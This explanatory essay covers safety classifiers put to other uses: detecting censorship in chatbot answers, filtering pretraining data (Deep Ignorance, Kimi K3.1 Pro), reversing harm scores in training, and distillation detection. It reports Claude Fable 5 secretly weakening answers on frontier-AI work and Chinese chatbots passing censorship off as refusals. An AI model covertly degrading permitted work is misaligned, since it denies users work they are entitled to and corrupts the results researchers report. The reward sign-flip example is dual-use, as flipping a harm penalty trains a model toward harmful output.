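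False positives are hard to define for a category such as "hostile attitudes". Two officers can disagree about whether a joke about the president is hostile, and no later event will prove either of them right. The people running a programme with such a category can therefore report almost any accuracy they like by choosing who labels the test data.

### Classifiers that detect censorship

Researchers have also used the same technique to detect censorship. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, by Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, introduces CensorshipDetector, a small encoder that estimates whether a Chinese text resembles writing that has passed through state censorship. The uncensored examples came from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, and the censored ones were 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia that reviews edits before publication.

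The classifier was right on 99.98% of encyclopedia articles held back from training. This is weak evidence that it can detect censorship, because the two encyclopedias differ in house style as well as politics. The team also tested it on news, where accuracy fell to 91%. It labelled 93% of 3,007 state media articles as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the New York Times as uncensored.

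Those results mean it wrongly flags about 13% of uncensored news. In a collection of 1,000 articles of which 50 were censored, it would produce about 46 correct flags and 123 false ones, so it is too unreliable to justify accusing a particular writer. It is better suited to comparing two large groups of texts, because false alarms that are equally common in both groups cannot create a difference between them.

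Ahmed and colleagues used it for such a comparison. Between November 2024 and January 2025 they asked seven Western models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to "tell me about" censored topics, dissidents and other subjects, using the same wording in Simplified and Traditional characters. They converted all the answers to Simplified before scoring them so that the script could not affect the scores. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "tense relations" with the Han majority, but when asked in Traditional characters it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

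When the questions were in Chinese, the classifier found significantly more answers that looked censored in Simplified characters than in Traditional for four of the seven models. The paper reports evidence of bias in all seven by combining several measures. One measure counts any difference in refusal rates, but the models mostly refused more often in Traditional characters, which mainland censorship does not easily explain. Without that measure, every model still shows a difference on at least one other test. With so many tests, some differences would appear by chance, so the evidence is stronger for the models as a group than for any single model.

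Waight (2026) also found that state control of the media makes models' answers more favourable to the state, particularly when people ask in the language of that media. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* suggests that the effect comes from state-coordinated articles in the training data. It compared a large public collection of Chinese web text with known state-coordinated articles and found close matches in 1.64% of the documents, or 3.1 million. Among documents that mentioned certain Communist Party meetings, the share reached 24%.

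These tools work only on text that researchers can obtain. Researchers can use them to compare what a model writes in two scripts, but not to examine a post that a platform deleted before anyone saved it.

### Moderation and censorship

People who defend moderation argue that its purpose and legal safeguards distinguish it from censorship, even when the software is identical. For example, a hospital that refuses to help a poisoner protects a possible victim, while a ministry that hides complaints protects itself. A legal basis alone does not distinguish the two, because Chinese censorship also has one. Ablove and colleagues note that China's rules for generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values". The argument therefore depends on safeguards that restrain the people in charge, such as narrow published rules, notice to the user, and an appeal to someone independent.

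By that standard, real systems differ. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to explain why it closed an account. When DeepSeek blocked a question on arrival, the user saw no warning and could not tell the block from an ordinary refusal.

A dispute over visas for moderators shows both the value of courts and the difficulty of using purpose to distinguish moderation from censorship. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who, in the government's view, had censored Americans. Biz Legal Services' *Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work* (2026) lists content moderation, fact-checking and misinformation research among the jobs that consular officers were to look for. Each side in the resulting lawsuit could say that it was defending free speech. On July 14, 2026, Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy for all applicants,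 finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by discriminating by viewpoint. His order came 14 months after the announcement and left the review of applicants' social media in place.

Critics of the whole approach reply that the infrastructure can outlast its safeguards. An operator whose filter scans every message and logs every flag has built almost everything a later government or owner would need for censorship or surveillance. Some AI companies already have a channel for referring users to the police. The swapped policy line, the leaked instruction that worked in ordinary chatbots and the request for "harmful" posts by "key persons" support the claim that such filters would be easy to convert to these uses and that people want to do so.

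None of those cases shows a company's safety classifier being repurposed for censorship. The Chinese chatbots had to censor from the start, and the surveillance tools in OpenAI's reports apparently used general-purpose models. Such repurposing is plausible, but these cases do not show how often it happens.

The argument is strongest about records. Any government can download a classifier, but it can get a list of the hospital's patients who asked about self-harm only if the hospital has kept one. The hospital could therefore keep its filter and store flags without names, or delete the names after a few days. This would make it harder to notice one person trying the same harmful question 50 times. That is probably a worthwhile tradeoff for a hospital, though a company guarding against biological weapons could reasonably decide otherwise.

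A third view is that states would build these systems whatever AI developers did, and Chinese history supports it. In 2007, news that more than 400 people, some of them children, had been held in slave-like conditions at brick kilns in Shanxi province spread online faster than officials could control it. An industry grew up to warn officials about the next scandal. By 2013, local governments made up 57% of the industry's clients, according to China Media Project. ChinaFile's *Message Control* describes how officials treated citizens' opinions as a threat to manage in their purchasing documents. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) finds that the industry has since added generative AI to its business.

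Refusals by American companies have had limited effect. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user also claimed that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines, where no foreign company could cut them off.

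Still, the argument that such systems would be built anyway leaves out differences in cost and quality. The Qianyue code named an American model, and its operators used ChatGPT for debugging, so foreign developers made their work somewhat easier. The argument is also most convincing for a state with China's money and engineers. A town government that could never pay for 333,000 hours of reading may be able to afford $1,500, and for such a buyer, developers' choices about what to release and whom to serve could determine whether the system exists.

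## Other uses by AI developers: training data, model steering and limits on rivals

AI developers also use classifiers to filter training data. A large language model learns from hundreds of billions of words, and a developer can score every document and remove the hazardous ones before training starts. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machine without any surrounding filter. Restoring knowledge that the model never learned is harder than leaving out a filter.

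A classifier needs different settings for filtering training data than for screening patients' questions. A false alarm removes one document out of hundreds of millions, and other documents probably contain most of the same facts, so the developer can use a much lower threshold than the hospital can. The categories also have to change. The hospital's policy blocks answers that give an amount that would injure someone, and a leaflet on overdoses gives such amounts. If a developer filtered its training data with the hospital's classifier, the new model might never learn which doses are dangerous, and it could not warn anyone about them.

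### Removing text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of filtering can keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They first checked documents against a list of keywords, which cleared about 92% of the documents in the main training set. Documents with two or more listed terms could then go to a small encoder trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Running the encoder took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

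The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. In the main phase of training, the filter removed every document that the keyword list caught, 8.4% of the total, without using the encoder to check them. The team used the encoder only in a shorter final phase, and only for one version of the filter. There it classified nearly half of the documents caught by the keyword list as harmless, which cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The results are therefore better evidence for removing text than for the classifier's accuracy.

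The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about dual-use biology, and in one of two test formats they did no better than guessing. On other subjects they did about as well. The team then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards the team had added after initial training. Training on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to quickly undo the added safeguards, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

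Filtering did not help when the prompt included a passage with the relevant facts, because the filtered models could use the passage as well as any other model. The hospital's assistant answers from retrieved leaflets, so it would gain little from a filtered model.

Ten thousand steps is also a small obstacle in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing this filter would cost less than $100 in rented computing for someone who already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues had expected the text to be the harder part, noting that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity collection they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

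When a classifier ranks text by hazard, the documents it flags for removal form a sorted list of what a malicious person might want to collect, which would otherwise take an expert to compile. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the flagged documents "in an abundance of caution". A developer has some reason to keep a sample, because nobody can check for false alarms once all the flagged documents are deleted. A small random sample is enough for that check, so the developer can delete the rest.

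### How much filtering achieves

Maiwald and colleagues ran a cleaner test on models that read protein sequences instead of words. They excluded viral proteins using biological labels, so classifier errors could not affect the result. The filtered models became worse at tasks on viral proteins and stayed about the same on others. The gap was wider for larger models and cost more to close, though only about $80 for the largest. On one task, most of the loss came from a single family of viruses and results for several other families hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the average would have overestimated the protection.

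Removing whole documents also discards harmless text when only a few sentences are hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one on medical text. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering documents made training about 30 times less efficient on medicine, and filtering tokens made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. The model also gave a tenth as many correct answers to common health questions.

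Anthropic has used a version of its constitutional classifier to filter training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lowered a model's score on four-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. Even without the filter, the model knew very little of the hazardous material, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much stronger model.

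### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can work when harmful and useful skills are as closely connected as attacking and defending computers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided some evidence in October 2026, when it removed security-related material from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

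According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as training continued. It traced this to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives a score. It took out both and kept ordinary programming. The company then compared versions of the model with and without the removal on its own test, which asks a model to exploit real software flaws:

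| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can often choose among several flaws. If the model's chances on two flaws were independent, it would exploit at least one of them 96% of the time, compared with 99% without the removal.

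The filter looks better when judged against Moonshot's modest stated aim. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, the unfiltered model would have overtaken DeepSeek's, and the released one did not. Moonshot was sensible to use the filter and to publish the comparison, since few developers report one. The filter probably slowed the spread of hacking ability a little, but it did not remove the danger of criminals using the model.

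The small effect fits the idea that hacking depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. A model that is good at reading and repairing code can work out a lot about breaking it. Facts about a particular pathogen, by contrast, come from a small number of documents, so a filter can find most of those documents.

### A harm score as a penalty or a target

A classifier's score can also shape a model during training. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives each answer a reward and adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. A simple reward that takes harm into account is

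reward = usefulness − λ × harm score

where λ sets how much harm counts. Suppose the hospital's model drafts two answers about sleeping tablets. One has a usefulness of 0.8 and a harm score of 0.6, and the other has 0.7 and 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the rewards are 0.50 and 0.65, so training favours the safer answer. If someone changes the minus sign to a plus, the rewards become 1.10 and 0.75, and training favours the more harmful one. The classifier and its scores are the same in both cases.

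Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, applied a penalty much earlier, while the model was still learning from general text. They filtered out medical text, again as a harmless stand-in, and then added training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text, the reverse of normal training. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring the lost knowledge took more than 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. If this holds for larger models and for truly hazardous subjects, it would improve on filtering with little extra effort, though someone with the right text could still restore the knowledge by training the model for longer. O'Brien and colleagues had earlier tried to go further than filtering by training models on deliberately false biology, but this failed and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions.

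The best-known reversal of a harm score comes from drug discovery. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues described an exercise with software that their company used to design possible medicines. The software normally penalized molecules that looked toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead, and within six hours the software had proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly dangerous. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, but they were worried by how little they had needed to change.

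This partly applies to text. A harm score can guide a search towards the worst text a model can produce as easily as away from it, and developers run such searches to find weaknesses before a release. But a text classifier scores how closely a passage resembles the harmful examples in its training data, and a passage can resemble them closely even if the information in it is wrong. The toxicity score in the drug exercise was also only a prediction, but it predicted a physical property that a laboratory could measure.

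Chen and colleagues found a gap of this kind by accident. Their best classifier on test documents written by another model was a large model with written instructions, which achieved an F1 of 0.96. But when they used it as a second stage after a smaller classifier to filter real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones. A score that is unreliable on ordinary web pages is likely to be even less reliable on text optimised to score highly, because the optimisation will also favour text that the classifier scores highly by mistake.

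A classifier also outputs only a score, so the facts have to come from the model that writes the text. If harmful knowledge was filtered out of that model's training data, rewarding it for harmful output would mostly teach it to sound dangerous. The risk is greater with a model that already has the knowledge, because the penalty for harmful output may be one of the few things preventing it from producing such text.

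### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used classifiers for a more contentious purpose when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The launch announcement described visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The 319-page system card, which documents the model's safety tests, also described a safeguard that would operate without telling the user. When Fable 5 detected work on building frontier language models, such as designing training systems or AI chips, it would keep answering but less effectively. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity.

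Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply heavy effects on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. They probably sent more than average, which would lower the percentage, but they would still have run into the limit regularly.

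Anthropic's stated reason was safety. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who would build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Recent models had become able to accelerate their own development, and Anthropic did not want to give other developers the same speedup. It said it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that it least wanted to help the developers most willing to ignore those terms.

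People who seldom agree with each other immediately criticized the policy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several of their responses. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that medical researchers would lose help with the AI part of their projects.

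The complaint about competition is hard to dismiss, because the limit serves both safety and commercial purposes. If the worry is about developers with poor safeguards, a rival with good safeguards should get full help, even though helping it could hurt Anthropic commercially. Anthropic already checks the credentials of security professionals who want fewer blocks, but at launch the limit depended on the subject of the request, not on the developer's safeguards. This doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere. Checking a rival laboratory's safeguards would be much harder than checking a security tester's licence, and a company can believe in a danger that it also profits from preventing. But outsiders could not tell which motive had led to the limit.

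The damage to research is easier to demonstrate. Suppose someone tests Fable 5 on 1,000 programming tasks, and the classifier flags 100 of them. If the model solves 80% of tasks at full strength and 50% when weakened, it will solve 770 in all, and the tester will publish 77% as the model's ability. A user who notices a poor answer cannot tell whether the model was weakened either, since models also give poor answers for ordinary reasons.

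Users who are not told that an answer was weakened do not know to complain, which also removes the main way of finding false alarms. If 0.01% of requests were truly frontier development and the classifier caught all of them, two of every three weakened answers would still go to people doing something else. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that many AI safety researchers could not tell whether their own projects would trigger the limit, and hesitated to use the model at all.

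A reasonable argument for not telling users about a limit is that an attacker learns much less from a slightly worse answer than from a visible refusal. The same post asks why, in that case, Anthropic did not hide its safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, where an attacker could do more damage. One possible answer is that a deliberately poor reply about a software flaw or a toxin could hurt an innocent person who relied on it. That is also a good argument against hiding the limit on AI research, since a secretly weakened answer could end up in somebody's product.

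Anthropic quickly backed down. Goldman reported on June 10 that the company would make the safeguard visible, and quoted a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize". The next day, the company announced in a post reproduced by WinBuzzer (2026) that flagged requests would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests in cybersecurity and biology already did. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper.

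Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* notes that the restriction itself stayed. The reversal addressed the corrupted research, since testers can now discard or rerun a flagged task, but not the objection about competition. It also only partly repaired trust. In an update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that the quick change was welcome but did not fully make up for what had happened.

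### Detecting distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do it with their own models, and Anthropic taught Claude to assess conversations by training it on a stronger model's assessments. Disputes arise when a rival collects the answers without permission. Fable 5's hidden limit was separate from its safeguard against distillation, although WinBuzzer described it as one. Suspected distillation triggered a visible fallback from the first day.

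A single request is weak evidence, because a student and a rival laboratory might both ask for the worked solution to the same problem. Stronger evidence comes from patterns across many requests, such as unusual volume, systematic coverage of subjects or groups of accounts that behave alike. Forkast mentions an earlier accusation by Anthropic that involved about 24,000 accounts. If each account asked 20 questions a day, they would collect 480,000 answers daily, and none would look busier than an ordinary user. A detector therefore has to compare accounts, which requires the developer to keep and analyse records of what all users ask.

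The security argument against copying a model is that the copy can acquire the model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier publishes the weights, nobody can add the safeguards later. The commercial argument is that copying a model is much cheaper than building the original. Both arguments apply to the accusation that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made against Moonshot in 2026. Forkast quotes him as alleging "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Fable to make Kimi K3.

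There is little public evidence that Moonshot copied Fable's answers. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattack tests fit the allegation. Fable's safeguards block most of the answers that would teach hacking, so copying its answers could explain the weak results. But the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal, which had more training on the same base model, solved 90.5% of Moonshot's own hacking tasks, so Kimi K3 may have had too little training of the right kind. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, thinks Anthropic's claims contain too few facts to be fully believable. Lambert also has little sympathy for the complaint if Chinese laboratories are only paying for answers and using them, even if this breaks the terms of service.

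Distillation detection is still easier to defend than the hidden limit on frontier work was. It responds to conduct that a developer can describe and, in principle, prove, whereas the limit responded to a subject that thousands of researchers work on. The user is also told about the fallback. However, the detector's scope shows that the motive is partly commercial, because a detector built only for security would protect the abilities that could do serious harm and ignore copying of harmless ones, such as writing poetry.

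### Questions to ask before reusing a classifier

These cases suggest that before a developer gives a classifier a new purpose or releases it to others, it should work out who sets the categories, who is told when something is flagged, who can audit the results, and what people could do with the classifier if its weights were open.

| Use | Who sets the categories | Who is told | Who can audit it | What the weights allow |
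|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues | Researchers, from a public collection | Everyone, through the paper | Anyone can test the released models; few can read the flagged text | Anyone can retrain the models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's data removal | Moonshot | Everyone, through the announcement | Outsiders can test the released model, but not the unfiltered one | Anyone can retrain it, and Moonshot cannot recall it |
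| Fable 5's limit at launch | Anthropic | Nobody affected | Anthropic alone | Weights are closed, so Anthropic can change the limit at will |
| Fable 5's limit after June 11 | Anthropic | The user | Users can report errors; only Anthropic sees the rates | The same |
| Distillation detection | Anthropic | The user | Anthropic, which holds the records | The same |

In four of the five rows, a company set the categories alone. That is tolerable for Moonshot, which made its own product weaker and gained nothing obvious beyond goodwill. It is much less tolerable when the choice harms the company's rivals. A developer in that position could have outside experts review its definition of "frontier development", as Anthropic did with its biology rules when it rewrote them, and could publish the definition with examples of what it does and doesn't cover.

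Telling people about a flag made the largest difference in practice. The classifier behind Fable 5's limit served the same purpose before and after June 11, but the visible version let researchers protect their results. Chinese chatbots that disguise censorship as ordinary refusals also fail to tell users about it. When a developer filters training data, there is no user to notify at the time, so the equivalent is for the developer to state what it removed and how much.

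Few developers publish details of how they filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI reused an existing filter for weapons-related material when preparing its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that such companies "are incredibly secretive". Some of this secrecy legitimately protects the flagged documents, but a developer could publish the share of data removed and a comparison with an unfiltered model without revealing them. Moonshot published such a comparison, and an outside tester with temporary access to the unfiltered version could have confirmed it.

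Because Kimi's weights are open, Moonshot cannot correct its filter in copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could reverse its policy within two days because every request goes through its own servers, but that control also allowed it to weaken answers in secret. People who run Kimi on their own machines know that Moonshot cannot later make their copy worse.

A developer that releases a classifier also loses control over how people use it. Suppose another hospital asks our hospital for its filter. Our hospital could send the written policy and a set of invented test questions, so the other hospital could build and check its own filter. It should withhold the log of flagged questions, because the log is a collection of the most dangerous questions anyone has asked.
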